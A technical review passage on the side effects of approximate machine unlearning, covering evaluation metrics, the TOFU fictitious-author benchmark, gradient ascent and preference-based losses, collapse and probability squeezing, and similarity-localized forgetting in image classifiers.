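# Side effects of approximate machine unlearning on retained knowledge, calibration and decision rules

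## What approximate unlearning aims at and how it is usually scored

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained machine-learning model. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) describes their goal as a model whose outputs follow exactly the same distribution as those of a model that never had the data. Approximate unlearning adjusts the trained model's parameters, typically through a short period of further training, until the model behaves roughly as if the data had been absent, with no guarantee of an exact match. Because the same parameters also store whatever else the model has learned, an adjustment aimed at one set of examples can change unrelated answers.

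### Why data have to come out of a finished model

*A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) traces machine unlearning to privacy law, specifically the right to be forgotten in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act. A person may exercise that right after a company has trained a model on her records, and deleting the records from a database does little if an attacker can still extract information about them from the model.

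People later sought unlearning for other reasons. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, mention removing copyrighted text such as the Harry Potter books, mislabelled or outdated examples, backdoors planted by poisoning the data, and knowledge that could help someone build biological, cyber or chemical weapons. They argue that these requests have two different goals. Someone who withdraws her medical record wants to remove that record's effect on the model, but doesn't want the model to forget medicine. A developer who wants to remove weapons knowledge collects some example texts, but wants to remove the knowledge itself, including whatever the model learned from texts that nobody collected. Triantafillou and colleagues propose using "unlearning" only for the developer's goal and calling the other "untraining", but most of the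 literature uses "unlearning" for both.

### The model to imitate

Let $D$ be the training data and $A$ the training procedure. The forget set $F$ is the part of $D$ whose influence must be removed, and the retain set $R = D \setminus F$ is the rest. The test set consists of examples from the same source that no model was trained on. The full model is $A(D)$. The retrained model $A(R)$ is trained only on the retain set, either from scratch or from the same pretrained starting point as the full model. An unlearning method edits the full model to produce the unlearned model $U$.

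The retrained model is the reference because it answers the counterfactual question directly. Whatever it still gets right about the forget set, it would have known anyway, and only the surplus in the full model is due to the deleted data. Two training runs with different random seeds end in slightly different parameters, so the formal definition compares distributions of models. An unlearning method satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $E$ of possible parameter values,

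$$\Pr[A(R)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U\in E]+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[U\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(R)\in E]+\delta .$$

With $\varepsilon=\delta=0$ the two distributions are identical. Most approximate methods for deep networks have no such guarantee, so their evaluation relies heavily on empirical scores.

Retraining a model without the deleted data is exact by definition, but it takes a full training run per request, which *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) considers impractical for large models or frequent requests. The developer must also keep the whole dataset, which is the main drawback according to *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026). Some exact methods need less computation, such as SISA, which Liu and colleagues describe. It splits the data into disjoint subsets and trains a submodel on each, so a deletion only requires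 retraining the submodel trained on the deleted example, but the developer has to plan for this before training.

When the goal is to remove a whole concept, the reference becomes a model trained on no instance of that concept, and usually nobody can list those instances. With a large pretrained language model, researchers often do not even know whether the texts in their forget set were in the training data.

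### The usual scores

Papers on approximate unlearning often report four metrics. Three are accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets. The fourth comes from membership inference, an attack that uses a model's outputs to predict whether a given example was in its training data. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) follows the common practice of averaging the absolute differences between the unlearned and retrained models on these four metrics to get the "average gap".

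The table gives part of his results for a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after the deletion of a random 10% of the training images. AMUN, his own method, fine-tunes the model on copies of the forget images, altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them. The method $\ell_1$-sparse fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing many parameters towards zero. Gradient ascent raises the training loss on the forget set. All entries except the gap are percentages, and the membership column gives the area under the attack's ROC curve (AUC), where 50 means random guessing.

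| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership AUC | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.49 | 100.00 | 94.33 | 50.00 | 0 |
| AMUN, with retain set | 95.45 | 99.57 | 93.45 | 50.18 | 0.62 |
| $\ell_1$-sparse, with retain set | 94.29 | 95.63 | 91.55 | 51.21 | 2.16 |
| Gradient ascent, forget set only | 4.77 | 5.07 | 5.09 | 49.78 | 68.53 |

The retrained model correctly classifies 94.49% of the deleted images, although it never saw them. This is nearly the same as its accuracy on the test images, as expected, because the deleted images are a random tenth of the training set and come from the same source as the test images. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny deleted half the training set, both accuracies fell but stayed close, at 92.09% on the deleted images and 91.85% on the test images.

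Zero is normally the wrong target for forget accuracy. A model that gets every deleted image wrong has learned to avoid those images' labels, which can make the images easier for an attacker to pick out. *LoTUS* (2025) calls this the Streisand effect. Getting every deleted image wrong is also hard to do without harming accuracy on the retained images, because the two groups look alike. Some papers report "unlearning accuracy", defined as one minus forget accuracy, which can make higher values seem better. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) explicitly warns against that reading, because what counts is the distance from the retrained model.

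How far forget accuracy ought to fall depends on how much the full model memorised. Triantafillou and colleagues use a score due to Feldman, which for an example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$ is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

A photograph of a cat labeled "chair" has a high memorization score, since a model gives that answer only if it trained on that photograph. An ordinary cat photograph scores near zero, and deleting it should change almost nothing. A similar score measures how much one training example influences the prediction for another. If the forget set strongly influences predictions for examples outside it, a model retrained without it will also do worse on those examples. Collateral forgetting therefore includes only the loss that retraining would have avoided, and the rest is not a fault of the unlearning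 method.

A retrained model's forget accuracy depends on what the forget set contains. If it contains every image of a class, a classifier retrained without those images cannot predict that class, so its forget accuracy is zero. If it contains invented facts, the retrained model has had no exposure to them and should get about a quarter of four-option questions about them right.

The $\ell_1$-sparse row shows that forget accuracy alone is a poor measure of unlearning. Among the eight methods with access to the retain set that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny compared, $\ell_1$-sparse came closest to the reference on forget accuracy, with a gap of 0.20 points, which is smaller than the spread between its own runs. But it also had the lowest retain and test accuracy of the eight.

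### Membership inference

Membership inference attacks work because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. In the original version, the attacker trains several shadow models, which stand in for the target model, on data he controls. He uses them to learn how a model's outputs on its training examples differ from its outputs on other examples. Unlearning papers often use only a single auxiliary classifier. After successful unlearning, the attack should be unable to distinguish forget-set examples from test examples.

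Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's attack reached an AUC of only 64.17 when separating the retrained model's retain set, which it was trained on, from test images. The useful range in this experiment was therefore 50 to about 64, and a score of 61 means that most of the trace of the forgotten data remains. A score near 50 can also mislead. Gradient ascent without the retain set scored a nearly perfect 49.78 because it had ruined the model. Accuracy was about 5% on every set, below the 10% expected from random guessing, which left the attack no difference to detect.

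*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) found that the usual attacks, which apply one attacker to all examples, overstate the privacy that unlearning gives. Attacks fitted separately to each example were much stronger. Vulnerability also varied widely between examples, so a good average can hide a few people whose data remain exposed. The paper also found that unlearning may reduce privacy for examples in the retain set, a side effect that none of the three accuracies measures.

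As Triantafillou and colleagues point out, the attack is the wrong test for hazardous knowledge. It may fail on every text in the forget set while the model can still answer questions about the subject using what it learned from other texts.

### Confidence and calibration

Accuracy records whether the top answer is right and ignores how sure the model was. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, among predictions with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. To measure departures from this with finite data, they sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and compare the accuracy of each bin with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the differences, and the maximum calibration error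 (MCE) is the largest of them:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,\qquad \mathrm{MCE}=\max_{m}\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 48 are correct, and 40 at confidence 0.6, of which 24 are correct. The first bin has accuracy 0.8 and a gap of 0.1. The second has accuracy 0.6 and no gap. The ECE is $0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0=0.06$, and the MCE is 0.1. Both measures use the absolute value of the gap, so overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size give the same score.

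ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If 30 of the 40 less confident predictions in the example were correct instead, the ECE would be 0.12 with two bins. With a single bin it would be zero, because the errors would cancel and average confidence and overall accuracy would both be 0.78. *Calibrate* (2022) includes a real classifier that looks well calibrated with bins of equal size but poorly calibrated between 0.5 and 0.9 with bins of equal width.

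A more serious limitation for unlearning is that ECE does not measure knowledge, so it can be low after unlearning whether the model has kept its knowledge or lost it. A model that has lost everything about a subject might guess among four options, giving each a probability of 0.25. It would be right about a quarter of the time, which matches its confidence, so its ECE would be close to zero. Its ECE would be better than that of the model in the worked example, which got 72 of 100 questions right. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) states that "a zero ECE is not necessarily good".

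The Brier score is a partial remedy, and it comes in two forms that are easy to mix up. *GRACE* (2025) has the simpler one, the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in the chosen answer and its correctness $g_i$, which is 1 or 0. The other form compares the model's probability $p_{ik}$ for every option $k$ with $y_{ik}$, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest:

$$\mathrm{BS}_{\text{answer}}=\frac1n\sum_{i}(c_i-g_i)^2,\qquad \mathrm{BS}_{\text{options}}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\sum_{k}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2 .$$

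Lower scores are better on both forms. On the first, the worked example scores 0.198 and the guesser about 0.188, so the guesser again does better because its confidence matches its accuracy. The second form reverses the order. If the worked-example model has four options and spreads its remaining probability evenly over the three it did not choose, it scores about 0.45, against 0.75 for the guesser. The second form is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score only by giving every option its true probability. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that ECE lacks this property.

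The full and retrained models may themselves be miscalibrated, so zero is also not the natural target for an unlearned model's ECE. Guo and colleagues found the networks of their day systematically overconfident, though *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families are both accurate and well calibrated. Guo and colleagues also saw test error fall from 29% to 27% late in the training of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, while its probabilities got worse, as measured by the log of the probability given to the right label. This suggests why a few extra training steps could disturb confidence while accuracy looks fine.

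### Three kinds of side effect

An unlearned model can differ from the retrained one in its knowledge, its confidence and how it arrives at its answers. Lost knowledge lowers accuracy on retained, test or neighbouring examples, but losses among neighbours are detected only if the evaluation includes the affected ones. Confidence can change without altering any of the model's top answers, so detecting the change requires checking the output probabilities.

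Changes in decision rules are harder to detect. A decision rule is the set of input features a model relies on and the way it combines them. Some rules rely on shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with the correct label in one dataset but are irrelevant to the question, such as a word that happens to occur mostly in correct options. Two models can have the same accuracy and ECE on a test set even if one relies on the content of the question and the other on that word. Their scores differ only when the cue is missing or misleading, so detecting a shortcut requires examining the inputs as well as the scores. For example, *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) uses an attribution method to rank the words in a text by their contribution to the prediction. It counts a prediction as a shortcut if the top three words are also among those most strongly associated with the predicted label across the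 dataset.

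## Forgetting fictitious authors: how gradient ascent and preference losses damage other answers

Researchers rarely know which texts taught a pretrained language model a given fact, so Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented facts for a model to learn and then forget. Their benchmark, *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), consists of 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote the pairs, but its first attempts were too uniform, with birth years bunched around 1975 and book titles full of words like "echoes" and "whispers". The researchers therefore specified each author's birthplace, genre, parents' jobs and similar details in the prompt.

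A model can learn these facts only by fine-tuning on the 4,000 pairs, so retraining means repeating the fine-tuning without the deleted pairs, which takes little enough compute to be practical. TOFU's three standard deletions remove 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 40, 200 or 400 questions, or 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

### Forget quality and model utility

Maini and colleagues compute three numbers for a question, including the length-adjusted probability of the correct answer and ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording reappears in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on ROUGE for questions about the invented authors before fine-tuning and 0.98 afterwards. Even without fine-tuning on these authors, the model therefore reproduces a good part of the reference wording, so a ROUGE near zero after unlearning is a bad sign.

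The third number, the truth ratio, compares false answers with a true one. GPT-4 paraphrased each correct answer $a$ as $\tilde a$ and wrote a set $W$ of five false answers on the same template, for example with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction". With $|w|$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer $w$, the ratio for a question $q$ is

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w\in W}P(w\mid q)^{1/|w|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}} .$$

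A value well below 1 means the model gives the true answer a much higher probability than the false ones. The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine results, which come from measuring the three numbers on each of three sets of questions. The sets cover the retained fictitious authors, real authors, and general world facts, in order of increasing distance from the forget set. One low result can pull this mean down sharply. If eight results are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 and the harmonic mean is 0.30.

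Forget quality measures how close the unlearned model is to the retrained model. Maini and colleagues compute the truth ratios of the forget-set questions under both models, then apply a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The score is the test's p-value. A score above 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference between the models at the usual threshold, which doesn't show that they are the same. The result also depends on sample size, because the test can detect much smaller differences with 400 questions than with 40.

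### The losses

Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the current model's probability for answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ the full model's. Gradient ascent (GA) minimises the log-probability of the forget-set answers,

$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{F}\,[\log\pi(y\mid x)],$$

which has no lower limit, since the logarithm falls without end as the probability approaches zero. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on retained data with a weight $\lambda$:

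$$L_{\text{GD}}=L_{\text{GA}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,[-\log\pi(y\mid x)].$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from work on aligning models with human preferences, where each question has a preferred and a rejected answer. For unlearning, as *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes, researchers pair the forget-set answer $y$ with a refusal $y^{+}$ such as "I don't know". With $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ and a temperature setting $\beta$, the loss is

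$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so training can succeed by making the refusal more likely while barely changing the probability of the old answer. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar result on one TOFU task, where DPO with a retain term lowered forget-set ROUGE to about 36% but left the original answers with a probability of about 84%. Maini and colleagues found DPO hard to optimise and trained directly on refusals instead, a method that later papers call IDK.

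Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps only the rejected half of DPO. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define it as

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\,\bigl[\log(1+r^{\beta})\bigr],\qquad r=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} .$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. To see how it slows down, write $u=\log r$, so that one example contributes $\frac2\beta\log(1+e^{\beta u})$. Its derivative with respect to $u$ is

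$$w=\frac2\beta\cdot\frac{\beta e^{\beta u}}{1+e^{\beta u}}=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}} .$$

Because $\pi_0$ is fixed, $u$ changes only through $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, whose gradient is the GA gradient. NPO is therefore GA with each example's gradient multiplied by $w$. At the start, $r=1$ and $w=1$. With $\beta=0.1$, $w$ falls to 0.54 at a log-ratio of $-10$ and to 0.013 at $-50$, while GA's weight stays at 1. As $\beta$ goes to zero, $w$ goes to 1 everywhere and NPO becomes GA.

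A 50-token answer reaches a log-ratio of $-50$ once each token's probability has dropped to 37% of its original value. For a single-token answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, a fall in probability from 0.61 to 0.07 gives a log-ratio of only about $-2.2$, at which NPO's gradient is still 89% as large as GA's.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object to the comparison with the full model. NPO tries to lower every answer relative to where it began, even an answer that the full model barely knew, and this effort comes at the expense of strongly memorised answers. Every weight also starts at 1, so the smoothing does nothing early on. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the full model from the loss. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives it in terms of the average log-probability per token, with a margin $\gamma$:

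$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right].$$

The same differentiation gives a weight of

$$\frac{2}{|y|}\cdot\frac{e^{\gamma}\,\pi(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1+e^{\gamma}\,\pi(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}} .$$

The push now depends on the answer's current per-token likelihood, so it starts out weaker for answers the model barely knew. Later tests on intent classifiers use the same loss.

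### Collapse in 2024 and results since

The first TOFU results were poor for every method. On the 1% deletion, none of the Llama-2 models that Maini and colleagues unlearned exceeded a forget quality of 0.01. Some reached high forget quality on the larger deletions, but by then they were useless. Models began to produce gibberish on all four sets of questions after as few as two epochs (passes through the forget set), even when the loss included retained data. One answer about an author's plans ended in "running running running".

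Before the model collapsed completely, unlearning did more damage to knowledge closer to the forget set. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make Llama-2 forget 5% of the fictitious authors, ROUGE fell sharply on both the forget set and the retained fictitious authors. It fell less on real authors and hardly changed on world facts. A test of general knowledge alone would have missed most of the loss.

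Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests on Llama-2-7B-chat and called the failure catastrophic collapse. Under GA, model utility soon fell to zero, while forget quality rose briefly and then fell too. On the 1% deletion, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step. A developer could in principle stop at the peak, but its timing varied from run to run with no visible pattern. On the 5% deletion, only the NPO variants achieved forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% deletion, only NPO with a retain term did so while preserving most of the model's utility. With retain weights of 5 and 12, this method also exceeded 0.05 after deletions of 50% and 90%, with utility above 0.55.

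Their explanation is how fast the parameters drift. For a logistic classifier with nearly unrelated inputs, they prove that the distance from the starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under GA, but only logarithmically under NPO. Language models do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but other evidence from that year also suggests that the GA term causes the damage. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) replaced GA in gradient difference with another forgetting loss, which removed most of the utility loss. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) compared existing methods with the retrained model on the forget set and found that their ROUGE was far lower, suggesting that they mostly produced nonsense.

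Newer experiments use newer models and often share a code base, *OpenUnlearning* (2025). *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests all the methods below with retain terms on the 10% deletion, using Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Its forgetting score combines four measures of how little of the forget set remains, and its utility score combines model utility with fluency. Each cell gives the forgetting score, then the utility score.

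| Model | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.09 / 0.71 | 0.03 / 0.75 | 0.01 / 0.73 |
| Retrained | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Gradient difference | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.45 / 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.70 |
| SimNPO | 0.35 / 0.70 | 0.28 / 0.74 | 0.18 / 0.72 |

With gradient difference, the utility score no longer falls to zero, but it still drops by between a fifth and a third. NPO comes close to the retrained model at 8B, although its 8B utility fell to 0.57 on the 5% deletion. SimNPO keeps its utility largely by forgetting less, and at 8B it is closer to the full model than to the retrained one.

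Model utility can also understate the damage. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports both model utility and extraction strength, which measures how easily a model can be led to reproduce a trained answer. When NPO was used to delete 5% of the authors from an 8B model, model utility fell 7%, from 0.628 to 0.584, while extraction strength on the retained authors fell 78%, from 0.924 to 0.207. The model may still be able to state some facts about those authors in different words, since extraction strength depends on verbatim recall. But a user who asked about a retained author would be unlikely to get the same answer as before.

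Settings matter as much as the choice of loss. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports utility of 0.596 for NPO and 0.593 for SimNPO on a 1B model, about the same as a full model's, but a forget quality of only $1.6\times10^{-10}$. High utility is not evidence of successful unlearning when the model has forgotten so little. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) tuned both losses on an 8B model and reached a forget quality between 0.63 and 0.97 with NPO on one deletion. On another, SimNPO's forget quality ranged from 0.003 to 0.967 over five random seeds, so a single run is weak evidence. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), which chose settings for forgetting and utility together, reports an average utility loss of 7.9% for NPO across the three deletions on a 1B model.

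Collapse still occurs. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) reproduced the sudden drop with GA and gradient difference on Llama-2-7B, and found that NPO's forget quality also declined late in training. In practice, deletion requests arrive one after another, and the damage accumulates. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), GA and IDK collapsed under a series of requests, while SimNPO's utility on a 1B model fell from 0.537 after the first request to 0.463 after the fifth.

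### Where the removed probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so whatever an unlearning step takes from one answer has to go to others. A multiple-choice question with four options shows how. Suppose a model scores the options 2, 1, 0 and 0. These scores, called logits, become probabilities through the softmax function, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. An ascent step of size $\eta$ on the first option changes each logit as follows:

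$$z_1\leftarrow z_1-\eta(1-p_1),\qquad z_k\leftarrow z_k+\eta\,p_k\quad(k\neq1).$$

With $\eta=2$, the probabilities are:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| One step | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Two steps | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Three steps | 0.003 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If option 1 is the fact to forget, a retrained model should assign a probability close to 0.25 to each option. Even removing option 1 and rescaling the other probabilities would give option 2 only 0.58. Two steps of gradient ascent instead give option 2, a wrong answer, a probability of 0.72, and forget accuracy counts the question as a success. NPO with $\beta=0.1$ gives almost the same probabilities after two steps, 0.07/0.71/0.11/0.11, because its weight shortens the step without changing its direction. A later section covers calibration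 measured on the TOFU authors.

Each remaining option gains in proportion to the probability it already has, which is why the runner-up's lead grows. From the second step on, options 3 and 4 lose probability too, though nothing in the loss targets them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and notes that it gets stronger as the suppressed answer becomes less likely and has less probability left to remove. The effect doesn't occur if the three other options start equal, because symmetry keeps them equal and the model ends up at a third on each.

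Real models show both outcomes. *ReLearn* (2025) compared the most likely next tokens before and after unlearning. In a Llama-2 model with several plausible candidates, NPO made the second candidate the most likely, while GA went further and scattered probability over random tokens. In a Gemma model with a single dominant candidate, the distribution flattened instead. The four-option example explains the rise of the second candidate better than the scattering, because it adjusts each logit independently, whereas a network's parameters are shared between tokens.

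With free-text answers, the next most likely answer is often the same fact in other words. Li and colleagues asked an unlearned 1B model in which language the fictitious Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes. The full model had answered that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO cut that answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.06 and ROUGE from 1.00 to 0.20, but the unlearned model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." A model that had never come across her might well guess English too, so their comparison with a retrained model is better evidence. They sampled many answers from the full model, sorted them by likelihood, and had a language model judge how close each was in meaning to the original. The most likely answers were the closest in meaning. NPO's answers were nearly as close as these, and considerably closer than the retrained model's.

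They also tracked the probabilities during training. At first, both GA and NPO raised the probabilities of likely alternatives as they lowered the target's. GA then wrecked the model, while the alternatives stayed high under NPO. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that, in general, such methods can displace probability but cannot delete it.

The same mathematics describes how the damage reaches other questions. Li and colleagues use a decomposition due to Ren and Sutherland. For a small step on a forget-set question $x_u$, the log-probabilities of the answers to a question $x_o$ change by approximately

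$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u).$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the push the loss gives to the logits for $x_u$. The kernel $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much a parameter change that moves those logits also moves the logits for $x_o$, and $\mathcal{A}$ applies the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Li and colleagues apply this formula to alternative answers to the same question, but the chain rule gives the same form when $x_o$ is a different question. Two TOFU biographies share a template and went through the same fine-tuning, so $\mathcal{K}$ is presumably large between them and much smaller between a biography and a question about world geography. That would explain the order in which Maini and colleagues saw knowledge disappear.

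### Retained data and constrained updates

The usual remedy is the retain term from gradient difference, which researchers now also add to NPO and SimNPO. It repairs the answers it trains on. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the 10% deletion, increasing its weight always raised model utility, while forget quality rose up to a weight of 2 and then fell. They suspect that the retain term preserves the form of a good answer while NPO removes the particular facts, so the model writes fluent sentences with the wrong names, much as a retrained model does.

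To limit computation, Maini and colleagues allowed only as many retained examples per epoch as there were forgotten ones. On the 1% deletion, five epochs therefore reach at most 200 of the 3,960 retained pairs. The rest are protected only by whatever carries over from training on those 200. *TOFU*'s retain score cannot separate the pairs used in unlearning from the rest, which is a reason to follow *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) and hold 400 retained pairs out of unlearning for evaluation.

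The protection also depends on which retain term is used. The ordinary training loss depends only on the probability of the reference answer, not on how the rest is divided among the other answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and three wrong ones 0.2 each. If unlearning moves the remaining 0.6 to one wrong option, the retain loss does not change, but the model's top answer is now wrong. Maini and colleagues also tested a term that penalises any divergence from the full model's whole distribution on retained questions. That term would penalise this shift, and it protects confidence as well as accuracy, though again only on the questions it samples.

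Zhou and colleagues try to prevent the damage instead of repairing it. They define "no side effects" as leaving the retain loss unchanged under a small update. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on retained example $i$, a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$ alters that loss by about $\langle g_i,\Delta\theta\rangle$. This is zero for every retained example exactly when $\Delta\theta$ is orthogonal to all the $g_i$, and so to the space $T$ that they span. Their method splits the forget gradient $g_F$ into a part inside $T$ and a part orthogonal to it, discards the part inside, and adds a normal retain step:

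$$\Delta\theta=-\rho\,\bigl(P_{\perp}\,g_F+P_{T}\,g_R\bigr).$$

$P_T$ and $P_\perp$ are the two projections, $g_R$ is the retain gradient and $\rho$ is the step size. Angles are measured in the optimiser's geometry, which rescales each parameter separately. The size of the discarded part measures how entangled a forget example is with the retained ones.

The method can be added to any of the losses above. The table shows extraction strength and model utility for a 3B model on the 5% deletion, before and after adding the method.

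| Loss | Retained authors (higher is better) | Forgotten authors (lower is better) | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.846 | 0.887 | 0.666 |
| Gradient difference | 0.227 → 0.312 | 0.033 → 0.033 | 0.503 → 0.582 |
| DPO | 0.310 → 0.323 | 0.197 → 0.206 | 0.102 → 0.187 |
| NPO | 0.145 → 0.133 | 0.060 → 0.063 | 0.483 → 0.433 |
| SimNPO | 0.607 → 0.798 | 0.247 → 0.109 | 0.634 → 0.667 |

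SimNPO improves substantially on both sides. NPO gets slightly worse on all three columns, which seems inconsistent with describing the results as Pareto improvements, although it improves on the same deletion at 8B. DPO's utility stays very low, lower than one would expect from its score on retained authors. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that DPO and IDK models answer even commonsense questions with "I don't know", which sharply lowers a harmonic mean.

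The guarantee covers only the first-order effect of one step, which explains part of the gap between it and the results in the table. For a step that only forgets, Zhou and colleagues bound the remaining effect by a term proportional to $\rho^2\lVert P_\perp g_F\rVert^2$, and these effects add up over a run. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps halves the total bound but doubles the computation. The accumulation is worst for GA, because its gradient does not shrink as forgetting proceeds. The projection in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* likewise slowed but did not stop the loss of utility over successive requests.

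The space $T$ is also an estimate, which Zhou and colleagues compute from a small batch of retained examples. They acknowledge that the method needs representative retained data. The guarantee does not cover a retained author whose gradient lies outside the span of that batch, or a real author left out of the retain set. Even for an example inside the batch, only the loss on the reference answer stays fixed, so the earlier case of 0.6 moving to one wrong option remains possible.

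Neither remedy controls the model's answers to the forgotten questions, which is where squeezing occurs. Li and colleagues sample the model's own confident answers to each forget-set question and suppress those along with the original. On the 5% deletion with the 8B model, this raised utility from NPO's 0.57 to 0.70 and the forgetting score from 0.49 to 0.53. The retrained model scored 0.67 and 0.57. The method does not directly protect answers about retained authors, and it suppresses a confident answer even when a retrained model would have guessed the same.

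## Deleting half of one image class: damage concentrated near the deleted examples

The TOFU experiments suggest that unlearning does the most damage to knowledge close to the forget set, but "close" only meant that one group of questions resembled another. An image classifier turns each image into a vector of features before choosing a label, so researchers can measure how similar each image is to the deleted ones. Dolgova and Stich (2026) measured this similarity in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* and compared unlearned models with retrained models image by image. The two differed most on images that resemble the deleted ones, a pattern they call localized collateral forgetting. For example, when they deleted the nines from a set of handwritten digits, the digits with features closer to those of the nines lost more accuracy relative to retraining.

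### Three ways to edit a classifier

In a classifier, gradient ascent (GA) lowers the probability of the correct label on the deleted images. Random-label unlearning trains on the deleted images with a random label for each, usually alternating with normal training on the retain set.

Influence unlearning tries to estimate where retraining would have ended. At the full model's parameters $\theta_{\text{full}}$, the gradients of the retain set and the forget set roughly cancel. If the loss is approximately quadratic there, with a matrix of second derivatives $H$, removing the forget set shifts the minimum to about

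$$\theta_{\text{retrain}}\approx\theta_{\text{full}}+H^{-1}\sum_{i\in F}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_{\text{full}}).$$

This is a single gradient ascent step, rescaled by the curvature of the loss. $H$ is far too large to compute for a deep network, so implementations approximate it and tune the step size.

### Why the damage follows similarity

Dolgova and Stich derive the effect of GA exactly for linear regression. The model predicts $x^\top\theta$ for a target $y$, with error $r=x^\top\theta-y$ and loss $r^2$. One ascent step of size $\eta$ on the deleted point $x_f$ is

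$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+2\eta\,r^{f}_t\,x_f .$$

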